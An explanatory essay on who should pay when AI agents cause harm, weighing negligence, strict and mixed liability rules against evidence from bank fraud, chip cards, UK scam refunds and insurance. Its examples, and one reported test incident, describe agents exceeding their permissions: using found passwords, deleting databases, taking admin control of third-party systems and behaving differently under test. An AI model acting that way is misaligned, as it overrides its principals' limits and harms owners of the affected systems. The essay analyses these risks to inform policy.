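The activity problem arises mainly when the victim is a stranger. When a deployer such as PocketOS is itself the victim, it bears the remaining $2,000 under a negligence rule. It also pays for its own precautions and, through the price it is charged, for the developer's, so it faces the full $5,500 and has good reason to decline a deployment worth only $4,000. A stranger such as Hugging Face has no influence over how many agents other firms run.

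A mixed rule solves the problem in this example. The developer pays for every loss unless the deployer was careless, in which case the deployer pays. The deployer spends $1,500 to avoid an expected bill of $6,000. The developer spends $2,000 to cut its expected bill from $5,000 to $2,000, and has to recover its remaining costs through its price. The deployment worth $4,000 no longer goes ahead. Shavell gets a similar result for careful cyclists and strictly liable drivers. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) includes mixed rules in its model of AI producers and users.

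The roles could also be reversed, with the deployer paying unless the developer was careless. Which version is better depends on which firm's precautions a court can see. In Shavell's example, a court can often establish how fast someone was driving but not how often they checked their mirrors. A negligence rule therefore encourages drivers to watch their speed more than their mirrors, while strict liability encourages them to watch both.

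A court can easily find out whether a password was in a shared folder, but it would struggle to decide whether another month of training would have made the agent less likely to use it. This favors a rule that makes the developer pay for accidents that happen despite the deployer's care. That rule also gives a developer that already meets the usual standard a reason to invent better safeguards. But the developer would have to charge more for heavier or riskier use, because a flat subscription gives the deployer no reason to consider the risk of each additional task.

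Legal costs could change the ranking of the rules. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Under strict liability for the deployer, victims receive $5,000 on average, so another $5,000 in legal costs would bring the total to $11,500, which is worse than having no liability. Under the mixed rule, victims receive $2,000 and the total would be $7,500, which is still better than having no liability. A negligence rule should produce fewer claims, but each one costs more because the parties argue about what reasonable care required.

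*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) adds that strict liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect if it makes insuring against injury more expensive without improving safety enough to make up for it.

### Bargains, empty pockets and mistaken courts

If bargaining were free, the firms could reach the $5,500 result under any of these rules. A strictly liable deployer would pay up to $3,000 for the developer's precaution, which costs $2,000. A strictly liable developer could offer customers a discount of between $1,500 and $4,000 for using narrow credentials. Even a victim who bore the loss could pay the two firms a total of $3,500 and save $8,000.

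The economist Ronald Coase is known for this argument, and Gabison and Xian use it to suggest that AI providers and users should divide the risk by contract once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable by default. Such contracts work best between firms that already deal with each other. Hugging Face couldn't have paid OpenAI to run a safer test because it didn't know about the test. The furniture maker could ask for a better-trained agent but would have trouble checking whether it had received one.

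The threat of liability is also weak if a firm has few assets. Suppose the deployer is strictly liable but has only $20,000. Without precautions, it expects to pay 10% of $20,000, or $2,000, in damages. Precautions would reduce that to $1,000 but cost $1,500, so the deployer takes none, and the total cost returns to $10,000.

A negligence rule would only partly help. If the developer were careful, the poor deployer would expect to pay $1,200 for being careless, which is still less than the $1,500 that care would cost. But a solvent developer would take its own precaution, so the total would be $8,000.

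A negligence rule also depends on courts setting the right standard. If they require neither the developer's training nor its approval step, the developer drops both and the total rises to $6,500. If they require too much, the developer may waste money. For example, courts might require an extra round of testing that costs $1,500 and cuts the chance of the loss from 2% to 1%. The testing prevents only $1,000 of expected loss, but the developer will do it to avoid $2,000 in expected damages, bringing the total to $6,000.

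Uncertainty can distort spending even if courts get the standard right on average. Shavell cites work by Richard Craswell and John Calfee showing that firms may take too much care to reduce the risk of a mistaken verdict. A firm deploying an AI agent could require a person to approve even harmless steps, and that person might stop reading the requests.

### Avoiding blame instead of losses

A firm can also reduce its liability without preventing any losses. If a developer pays only when its agent exceeds the customer's permission, the developer has a reason to ask for very broad permission. If the customer agrees during setup to let the agent "take any steps needed to finish the task", almost nothing the agent does would be unauthorized.

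A deployer that pays only for what it permitted is tempted instead to save the $1,500 by writing "never buy anything without approval" while still giving the agent a login that can buy. It may also be tempted to write vague instructions, which make it easier to keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. Courts could weaken both temptations by giving more weight to the agent's credentials, spending caps and approval settings than to the wording of its instructions.

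Approval requests can serve the same purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticizes current rules for exposing the human supervisor who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the faulty memory or retrieval system that caused the error. Under such rules, a developer could add more approval requests just so that some person had approved whatever went wrong.

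Poor records can be even more profitable. In the example, a developer that skips the $2,000 precaution expects to pay $5,000 if victims can always prove what happened. If it also stops keeping detailed logs, and victims can then prove their case only 35% of the time, its expected payment falls to $1,750, so skipping the precaution saves it money.

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) analyzes this problem for AI that acts as a doctor, where the developer can design both the advice and the record that courts later rely on. Liability for the AI's errors can work very well if the record distinguishes them from the patient's failure to follow advice. Otherwise, the payments that deter the AI's errors also protect patients from the consequences of their own carelessness.

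The same problem arises with the bracket order. If the log shows the purchase but not which login the agent used or where the agent found it, no one can tell from the log whether the mistake was the developer's or the furniture maker's.

Courts could increase damages to make up for the cases that victims can't prove. If a victim has a 35% chance of proving the case, Shavell's formula would raise damages from $100,000 to about $286,000. But courts don't know the chance of proof, and careful firms wrongly found liable would also have to pay the higher award. Presuming carelessness when a firm can't produce its logs is a better remedy, because courts wouldn't have to estimate that chance.

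Firms may also hide what they learn after an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies and insurers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers and suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Other firms then can't learn from the accident. Proposed remedies include disclosure requirements and a government database that accepts anonymized reports. The database seems worth having under any liability rule, though a firm with only a few customers might struggle to stay anonymous.

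### Where the formal models disagree

Several recent economic models of AI liability reach different conclusions, partly because they assume different things about what customers know. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) studies software that gives a person advice. If users judge its accuracy correctly, making them pay for all the harm works well, because they will pay more for a better product and the manufacturer then has a reason to improve it.

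*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) instead assumes that customers can't see how much the developer has invested, so a developer that improves its system can't charge more for it. If only the user is liable, the developer invests nothing, although the user checks the AI's output exactly as much as it should. This is close to the $6,500 outcome in the example.

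Making the developer liable restores its reason to invest, but it can also weaken the user's reason to check. Some users will even adopt the AI partly to shift liability to the developer if something goes wrong. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the user should be liable only if encouraging human checking is critical. As the technology becomes more accurate, checking matters less and the case for holding the developer liable grows.

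That conclusion needs some care when applied to agents, because it comes from a model in which the AI makes a recommendation and a person decides, whereas a purchasing agent can sign an order before anyone reviews it. A more accurate agent may also be no better at respecting limits, and one that is better at finding suppliers could also be better at finding passwords it isn't authorized to use.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) find that when users overrate the software, the manufacturer can take advantage of their confidence and underinvest. But if the manufacturer has to pay for all harm, users stop exercising their own judgment. A negligence rule for the manufacturer generally solves both problems, provided a court can tell how good the software should have been.

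*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, a later paper by Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), deals with users who stop paying attention. In one example, strict liability makes a highly autonomous product more profitable than a less autonomous one. But the manufacturer earns 2 by selling it at a high price to the 75% of users who understand their own inattention, and only 1 by selling it at a lower price to everyone, so the other 25% go without. Obidzinski and Oytana treat this as a loss because they assume the AI is safer than an unaided person. If an agent is more dangerous than the employee it replaces, slower adoption could be a benefit.

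*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. In that market, moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nobody's safety spending or profits, because the provider charges higher fees.

This conflicts with the worked example, where moving liability from one firm to the other changed which precautions they took. The results differ because, in Tsoy's analysis, a liable provider negotiates with each customer over both the fee and the customer's safety spending, so the parties can undo whatever split of liability the law imposes. The provider may still invest too little in its model, because it chooses that investment before negotiating and receives only part of the benefit.

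Adding new liability is different from shifting existing liability. Tsoy finds that new liability directly encourages safety spending but also discourages it by making the business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if most of the expected harm is preventable. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare omits harm to consumers, although an extension includes it.

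Researchers also disagree about the effect of minimum safety standards. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology, and finds that a weak standard can reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's model, which simplifies costs and leaves out direct competition and bargaining.

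These results are theoretical, and none rests on data about how firms contain AI agents. Which model fits best probably depends on the customer. A large bank can test an agent, negotiate the contract and demand changes, so it may matter little whether the law makes the bank or the developer pay first. The furniture maker accepts standard terms and can't inspect how the agent was trained. The choice of rule is likely to have a much larger effect on what the developer spends in that case, and in cases where the agent harms strangers, who never negotiate at all.

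## What happened when liability was moved in other fields

No published study appears to measure whether firms contain their AI agents better when the law makes them pay for what the agents do. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability among all the parties to an agent's failure, so researchers can't compare results before and after such a change.

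The closest studies are about different questions. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) examines how developers of AI agents decide which risks to address. Developers concentrate on risks close to the product's purpose, such as unreliable performance, and give less attention to wider ones, such as loss of privacy. That fits the theory that firms neglect harm they don't pay for, but the study wasn't designed to compare liability rules.

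*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) varied who bears a loss, but among AI agents instead of firms. When the agents ran Gemini 3 Pro, changing only which of them would suffer the consequences shifted their behavior by 60 percentage points relative to a cooperative benchmark. Several of the patterns reversed with other models. An agent's reaction to a rule is also poor evidence of how much its developer would spend on containment.

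The best evidence therefore comes from fields where a law or contract moved losses from one party to another and somebody counted the fraud or deaths that followed.

### Cash machines

In the United States, when a customer denies making a cash withdrawal, the bank has to prove what happened. British banks in the 1980s and early 1990s usually insisted that their systems could not be wrong, so customers had to prove otherwise without seeing the banks' records. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson surveyed how these systems failed and argued that the American rule gave banks a stronger reason to secure them.

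Most of the frauds Anderson found came from mistakes in building and managing the systems, not from code-breaking. His *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015) describes how some banks printed full account numbers on receipts, so a thief who watched a customer type a PIN could get the number from a discarded slip. Fixing that costs almost nothing, but a bank has little reason to do it while its customers bear the losses. The American rule also didn't lead to a surge in dishonest claims. Anderson reported an estimate that false claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year.

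His comparison has no matched fraud rates for the two countries, whose banking systems differed in many other ways. He was also an expert witness in a case 2,000 people brought against 13 banks, so he wasn't a neutral observer. In 1994 a writer on the cypherpunks mailing list objected that American banks were no more secure, only better at covering up fraud, which is hard to rule out because the banks hold the figures.

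Victims of AI agents face the same difficulty when the developer or deployer holds the logs. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* adds that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk.

### Chip cards

Criminals can easily copy a payment card's magnetic stripe. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, which makes a copy nearly useless, but only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. From October 2015, the American card networks made shops without chip terminals pay for in-person fraud on chip cards. The bank that issued the card still paid if both it and the shop had adopted the technology, or if neither had.

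Card issuers and merchants adopted chip technology quickly. Fumiko Hayashi, a vice president at the Kansas City Fed, reports that purchases using both a chip card and a chip terminal grew from under 5% of in-person debit and credit transactions in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The number of Visa chip cards rose from 160 million to 521 million in less than four years, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*.

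Fraud was another matter. Hayashi's figures for debit cards, in cents per $100 of in-person spending, are:

| Type of fraud | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, on networks that traditionally use a PIN | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Counterfeit cards, on Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Lost or stolen cards, on networks that traditionally use a PIN | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Lost or stolen cards, on Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 1.6 | 4.5 |

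Counterfeit fraud on the three large networks fell to 6.6 cents per $100 in 2017 and then climbed back. Hayashi suspects that criminals copied the stripe onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that terminals would read the stripe instead. Those networks also traditionally asked for a signature instead of a PIN, and in 2018 they stopped requiring the signature, so a thief could use a stolen chip card. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

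The chip-card liability shift rewarded shops for installing a chip terminal, whether or not fraud fell. A shop with one generally stopped paying for counterfeit-card fraud, even when a criminal got around the chip. A law that excused every deployer with an approval step could likewise reward deployers for adding the step, even if it didn't prevent unauthorized actions.

The losses did move. An earlier Kansas City Fed study found that shops' loss rate on in-person signature purchases rose sixfold at first. By 2021, shops bore 7.9 cents in losses per $100 on the three large networks, and card issuers bore 4.3. Cardholders' losses also rose, to 2.5 cents, although the rules protecting them hadn't changed, and Hayashi doesn't know why.

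In many countries, online fraud surged as soon as chip cards made fraud in shops harder. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi 2025) finds no such surge there. On the three large networks, fraud in remote debit purchases had already risen from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, and it kept rising at about the same pace afterward. One explanation is that American firms already had good online defenses. Another is that fraud in shops stayed so easy that criminals had no need to move online.

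It's hard to tell how much of this the liability shift caused. The networks announced it three or four years in advance, so some firms had prepared before 2015. Gas stations had a much later deadline, which left criminals with places to use copied cards. Hayashi's figures also leave out credit cards and smaller debit card issuers.

### Tricked bank customers in Britain

Britain made two firms share liability for payment scams. If a criminal tricks a customer into sending money, the customer has authorized the payment, so the usual refund rules don't apply. Many large banks had joined a voluntary code on these scams, and in 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most firms outside it refunded far less. The firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. Since October 2024, the sending and receiving firms have had to split eligible refunds equally.

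*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that the value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the reimbursement rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR (2026) gives a higher figure of 88% over 18 months because it counts only claims that qualify under the rule.

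The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, but it changed some firms' incentives much more than others'. Firms outside the voluntary code were more likely to report major new investment. At one of them, the chief executive led a review that added payment holds and better monitoring, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%.

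This is what one would expect if liability worked, but it isn't proof. The worst firms had the most room to improve, and firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year anyway. Losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting. Firms had known the final rules since December 2023, so they may have prepared early, or the drop may have had nothing to do with the rule. Frontier Economics thinks scams would otherwise have grown, partly because criminals have better AI tools, in which case the 21% figure is too low.

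Some fraud probably shifted to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses from scams that sent money abroad, which the rule excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule.

These shifts make it unclear whether the rule was worth its cost. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for scams that victims are slow to report, and subtracts £39 million on the assumption that the rule caused the whole rise in international scams. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

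There was no sign that customers became careless because they expected refunds, but only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025. A company that deploys AI agents would be more likely to know what it could claim.

The regulator had also begun publishing firms' fraud records in 2023. Firms used them to compare themselves with rivals, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that publication changed what they did. In this case, at least, having to pay was a stronger incentive than bad publicity. The rule also makes online platforms pay nothing, although 69% of scams by number and 30% by value begin there. A law that made only an AI agent's deployer pay would leave out developers in the same way.

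### Drivers who are harder to sue

By 1975, 16 American states had limited drivers' liability for injuries they caused by adopting no-fault car insurance. Under these laws, injured drivers claim from their own insurer and usually can't sue the other driver unless their injuries pass a threshold. That saves legal costs, but it also removes part of a driver's financial reason to be careful.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier studies hadn't separated the effects of the two changes. To separate them, Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states where insurance was compulsory but drivers could still sue. They estimated that no-fault raised road deaths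 by about 6%. Nationwide, that would be at least 2,400 more deaths a year.

The estimate is fragile. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis covered only the years close to each state's change in the law, though that analysis also had much less data. Earlier results conflict. Landes found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, but Zador and Lund reran her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other teams found no significant effect, and a 2001 study by Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found an increase.

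Deaths are also an odd measure of the effect. Knowledge at Wharton explains that no-fault restricts lawsuits over relatively minor injuries, and a family can usually still sue over a death. To increase deaths, the laws would have to make people drive less carefully in general, with some of the extra accidents being fatal.

Even if liability's true effect on drivers is small, it could matter more to a firm that runs AI agents. Drivers also take care because a crash could kill them. A company whose agent breaks into a stranger's server faces no such danger, and it is more likely than a driver to calculate what an accident would cost.

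### Employers and workplace deaths

Workers' compensation is the closest of these cases to the proposals for strict liability. Before it, injured American workers had to prove that their employer was negligent, and could still lose if they had known about the danger or been careless themselves. According to the economic historian Price Fishback, only about half the families in samples of fatal accidents received anything, and those that did typically got about a year's income. Most states replaced this system between 1911 and 1920. Employers then had to pay for workplace accidents regardless of fault, but usually no more than two-thirds of lost wages.

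Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that workplace death rates would rise by more than 20% without workers' compensation. They used workers' survey answers from 1982 and federal data on deaths by occupation. Employers whose workers have more accidents often pay higher insurance premiums, which gives them a reason to prevent accidents. But every state had workers' compensation by 1982, so Viscusi and Moore had no data from a state without it and extrapolated from differences in benefits.

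Workers' compensation made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after states adopted it, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose. A likely reason is that factory owners could put guards on machines, while mine owners had little control over miners who worked in scattered underground rooms and rarely saw a supervisor. A business that deploys an AI agent trained by another company is in a similar position to the mine owner, because it can't control the agent's training even if it has to pay for the harm.

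Employers also passed on some of the cost, as the provider does in Tsoy's model, since non-union workers' wages fell when the system began. But passing on the average cost need not remove the incentive to prevent accidents, because an employer that pays the going wage still saves money if fewer accidents lower its own premiums.

### Frequent losses and rare ones

Banks can learn quickly from their losses. British customers made about 35,000 scam payments a month even after the new rule, so a large bank can try a new warning screen, soon see whether it works, and compare the money it saves with its cost. A developer whose agents make millions of purchases could test safeguards against unwanted orders in the same way, so the British results are a reasonable guide to what liability might achieve for such a developer.

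Serious break-ins are too rare for that. Suppose a developer's agents cause one a year on average, and each is independent of the others. The chance of a year without any is

$$e^{-1}\approx 37\%.$$

A safeguard that halves the risk raises the chance of a year without an incident only to about 61%. The developer therefore learns very little from such a year about whether the safeguard works, and a manager who wants to cut the containment budget can cite that year as a reason. Test runs and blocked attempts provide more data, but an agent may behave differently in a test, and break-ins vary much more than card fraud does.

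Some breaches also go unnoticed. Someone whose files an agent has copied may never find out, whereas scam victims usually discover eventually that money is missing. Victims of investment scams may still take 18 months to report the loss.

Displacement would probably take a different form with AI agents. Criminals look for payments that the rules don't cover, but an agent that breaks into a server to finish a task doesn't choose its victim based on who would be liable. People who plant instructions for agents might still target the least protected ones, and firms could move risky work to countries with weaker rules.

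In the more encouraging cases, the party that had to pay could buy a precaution that already worked, such as a payment hold or a machine guard. Narrow credentials and spending caps are precautions of this kind, so liability could plausibly make more firms use them. But nobody yet knows how to train an agent that reliably stops at its limits, and a developer that had to pay for every failure might sell fewer agents. For rare disasters, lawmakers could instead require specific checks, as the Market Access Rule does for brokers, so that firms have protections in place before a disaster happens.

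## Whether the liable party can pay: contracts, insolvency and insurance

The British banks that had to refund scam victims could afford the refunds, but a judgment against the furniture maker is worth much less to the supplier if the furniture maker has only $8,000 in the bank. A firm that pays may recover the money from an insurer, or from another party under a contract signed before the agent did anything wrong.

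### What the terms of service provide

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the model's output. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", with no warranty that it will work properly. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement gives customers slightly more protection, because OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation. A customer could rely on that warranty if the documentation stated that an agent would ask before buying anything.

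OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require users to set appropriate limits, supervise their agents and take responsibility for actions the agents take "on your behalf". A user could argue that a purchase it had forbidden was not made on its behalf. OpenAI would reply that the terms also required the user to monitor its accounts and review what the agent did.

The terms for agent products are similar. Cloudship, a small agent platform, says in its *Terms of Service* that it isn't responsible for what a customer's agents do and that the customer must indemnify it for claims arising from the agents' actions. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes Cursor's terms from September 2026, which make users bear all the risks of using its "Suggestions", a word that poorly describes actions an agent takes without asking, such as deleting a database. Anysphere, the company that makes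 Cursor, excludes all its liability for beta features in its *Master Services Agreement*.

Liability caps are lower for individuals than for most businesses. A person who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and $240 under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). Either amount would cover only a small part of the extra $1,800 for the airline ticket.

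| Terms | Most the developer owes | Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Outsiders' claims the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property | Claims related to the customer's inputs or misuse |
| OpenAI, business | 12 months' fees, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted willfully | Intellectual property | Claims related to the customer's applications, content or breaches |
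| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None | Nearly any claim related to the user's use of the service |
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None | None, unless the user is a business |

The caps in the business agreements don't apply to the indemnities, so OpenAI would have to cover a $1 million copyright judgment against its customer in full. But it would owe no indemnity if the customer's agent broke into a stranger's server.

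### Who bears a $1 million loss

Suppose a delivery company pays Anthropic $60,000 a year for a model and builds its own agent on it. The agent deletes the company's booking database. The company loses $700,000 in data and business and spends $300,000 on engineers to rebuild the system.

Anthropic's business terms exclude liability for lost data, profits and revenue, so the company can't recover the $700,000. It may be able to recover some of the engineers' bill, but the cap limits that claim to $60,000, even for negligence or strict product liability. The company therefore bears at least $940,000 of the loss, and the whole $1 million unless it can show that Anthropic did something wrong.

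Suppose the agent breaks into a stranger's warehouse system, and the stranger wins $1 million from the delivery company. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply, because the claim isn't about intellectual property. The company could ask Anthropic to contribute, arguing that the model was badly trained, but the cap would probably limit that contribution to $60,000 as well.

The stranger could instead sue Anthropic, which can't use the cap against someone who never agreed to it. If the stranger won, Anthropic might try to recover the money from its customer, the delivery company. The customer must indemnify Anthropic for outsiders' claims "related to" its inputs, which include the instructions it gives an agent. If that clause is read broadly, the delivery company would owe the whole $1 million because it typed the task.

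A court might well reject that reading. The indemnity excludes claims that arise from Anthropic's own violations of law. California law, which governs the contract for American customers, also generally requires clear wording to make one party pay for the other's active negligence. If the indemnity didn't apply, the cap would help the customer, since it limits both parties' liability.

### When the terms fail

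Courts refuse to enforce some of these limits. California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that the rule also bars contracts that limit damages for willful injury. The rule wouldn't help the delivery company much, because its complaint is about carelessness, and American courts usually enforce caps on damages for ordinary negligence in contracts between businesses.

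Consumers have stronger protection in Europe. Under a 1993 EU directive and Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. A developer that made a shopping agent without reasonable care would struggle to defend a $100 cap on its liability for a $2,000 mistake. British businesses can also challenge some standard terms as unreasonable, but Irish law governs Anthropic's terms for British business customers, which may make such a challenge harder.

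These terms don't bind strangers, but some businesses that an agent deals with have their own contracts with its developer. Merchants that list products with OpenAI agree to its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which limit OpenAI's liability to $1,000. If the bracket supplier had listed its products this way, OpenAI might argue that the limit covered the bracket order too.

According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic warned investors in its share offering prospectus that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do. It also listed as unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when they bind the person or organization that deployed it.

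The public version of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, mentions possible claims for negligence, product liability and failure to warn (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). These warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to pay, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for leaving something out. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is 93 pages long (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

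According to one disclosure, four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed someone's personal data. Unless that third party was a customer, no contractual cap limits its claim, though its financial loss may be small.

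### Defendants without enough money

A company whose liabilities exceed its assets is *judgment-proof* for the excess. Its shareholders ordinarily don't have to pay it, so the company has too little reason to prevent large losses, as in the earlier example of the deployer with $20,000. A deployer could deliberately make this worse by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

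Large developers can pay ordinary claims, but no company could pay for a sufficiently large disaster. If an agent caused $500 billion of damage, a developer worth $100 billion would lose everything, and victims would collect at most 20 cents per dollar of damage.

One remedy is *joint and several liability*. Suppose a court finds a deployer 70% responsible for a $1 million loss and the developer 30%, and the deployer has only $50,000. If each owes only its own share, the victim receives $350,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim receives the full $1 million, and the developer pays $950,000. The developer would then have good reason to check whether its customers are insured, though it might stop selling to small ones instead. This remedy doesn't help if none of the liable parties can pay.

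A *minimum asset* rule would require anyone running a risky agent to hold a set amount of assets. That gives the deployer something to lose, but it shuts out small firms whose agents would do more good than harm. *Compulsory insurance* lets those firms take part by paying a premium instead. Steven Shavell showed in 2005 that compulsory insurance works best when insurers can see how careful their clients are. If they can't, a fully insured client has little financial reason to take care.

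The required amount can also become outdated. American trucking companies must generally carry at least $750,000 of liability cover to haul ordinary freight, and that figure has not changed since the 1980s. Lawmakers would find it even harder to choose a figure for AI agents, which could cause anything from a wrong dinner booking to a hospital shutdown.

Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers punitive damages for near misses, while they still have money. This works only if smaller incidents with the same cause usually come before a disaster. Many American states forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so the developer would have to pay the award itself, and a small developer might be unable to.

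### What insurers cover

A company's ordinary liability insurance may not cover harm caused by its AI agent. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by Verisk, which writes many of the industry's policy forms. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

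The exclusions are optional, so a deployer has to check whether its own policy includes them. The definition covers systems that are trained on data and can create content or responses, which probably includes an agent built on a language model. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, so few claims about modern office work may be clearly outside it.

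The new exclusions make little difference to the bracket order, because general liability policies were never meant to cover a company's unwanted purchases or most other purely financial losses. A cyber policy might pay to restore PocketOS's database, but only if its wording covered damage by the customer's own software as well as by intruders. The exclusions matter more for physical harm and for reputational harm, such as the attack on the software maintainer.

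Some insurers now sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, such as when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy may not cover an agent that uses a password it finds if it would have done the same when it was assessed, because its performance hasn't declined.

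The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard called AIUC-1. To be certified, a company must document its controls and submit its agent to tests, including simulated attacks. Testers repeat these every quarter, which matters because a model update can suddenly change an agent's behavior. In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1.

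### Whether insurance improves containment

A company that expects its insurer to cover its losses may have less reason to contain its agent. Insurers counter this with deductibles, which leave part of each loss with the client, and with conditions on coverage. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that let employees log in with only a password. An insurer could similarly require a deployer to give its agent credentials with narrow permissions, cap its spending and keep separate backups. These measures are easy to check, and a small business might first learn of them from its insurer.

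The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more skeptical, arguing in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce risk, partly because competitors can copy any better precautions an insurer pays to discover. Some cyber insurers tend to send lawyers instead of safety engineers, which fits that view. For AI agents, insurers also lack the years of claims data they would need to judge which safeguards deserve a discount.

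Insurers' larger problem is that many agents may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 loss. The expected cost is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \$50{,}000 = \$5\text{ million a year.}$$

If the failures are independent, the insurer will almost never have more than about 130 claims in a year, which would total $6.5 million. But suppose all the deployers use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a bad update makes every agent fail. The expected cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $500 million. A loss that large may make the insurer insolvent too, leaving the victims unpaid.

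Insurance is therefore most likely to improve containment among ordinary deployers, because insurers can inspect their credentials and backups. It will mostly spread the losses from a developer's rare disasters, unless insurers learn to assess the model itself.

### Compensation funds and the nuclear model

A compensation fund pays victims regardless of who was at fault. Haykel calls this the "net", and its main advantage is speed. The American vaccine injury program is one such fund, financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. A similar levy on agent subscriptions could compensate a stranger whose files an unidentified agent had deleted, if the stranger could show that an agent did it.

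A flat levy gives developers no financial reason to contain their agents, because a careless developer pays the same rate as a careful one. The fund could charge more to developers whose agents cause more claims, much as workers' compensation insurers charge more to employers with dangerous workplaces. But the fund would then have to identify the agent responsible for each claim, which requires some of the investigation it was meant to avoid.

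The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines insurance, shared payments and a cap for American nuclear accidents. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual installments, even if its own plants ran perfectly. With about 95 reactors, the total available is

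$$\$0.5\text{ billion} + 95 \times \$0.166\text{ billion} \approx \$16.3\text{ billion.}$$

Liability stops there, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses. For the most serious accidents, operators must give up the defense that they weren't at fault. The Act's largest test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses but didn't trigger the shared payments.

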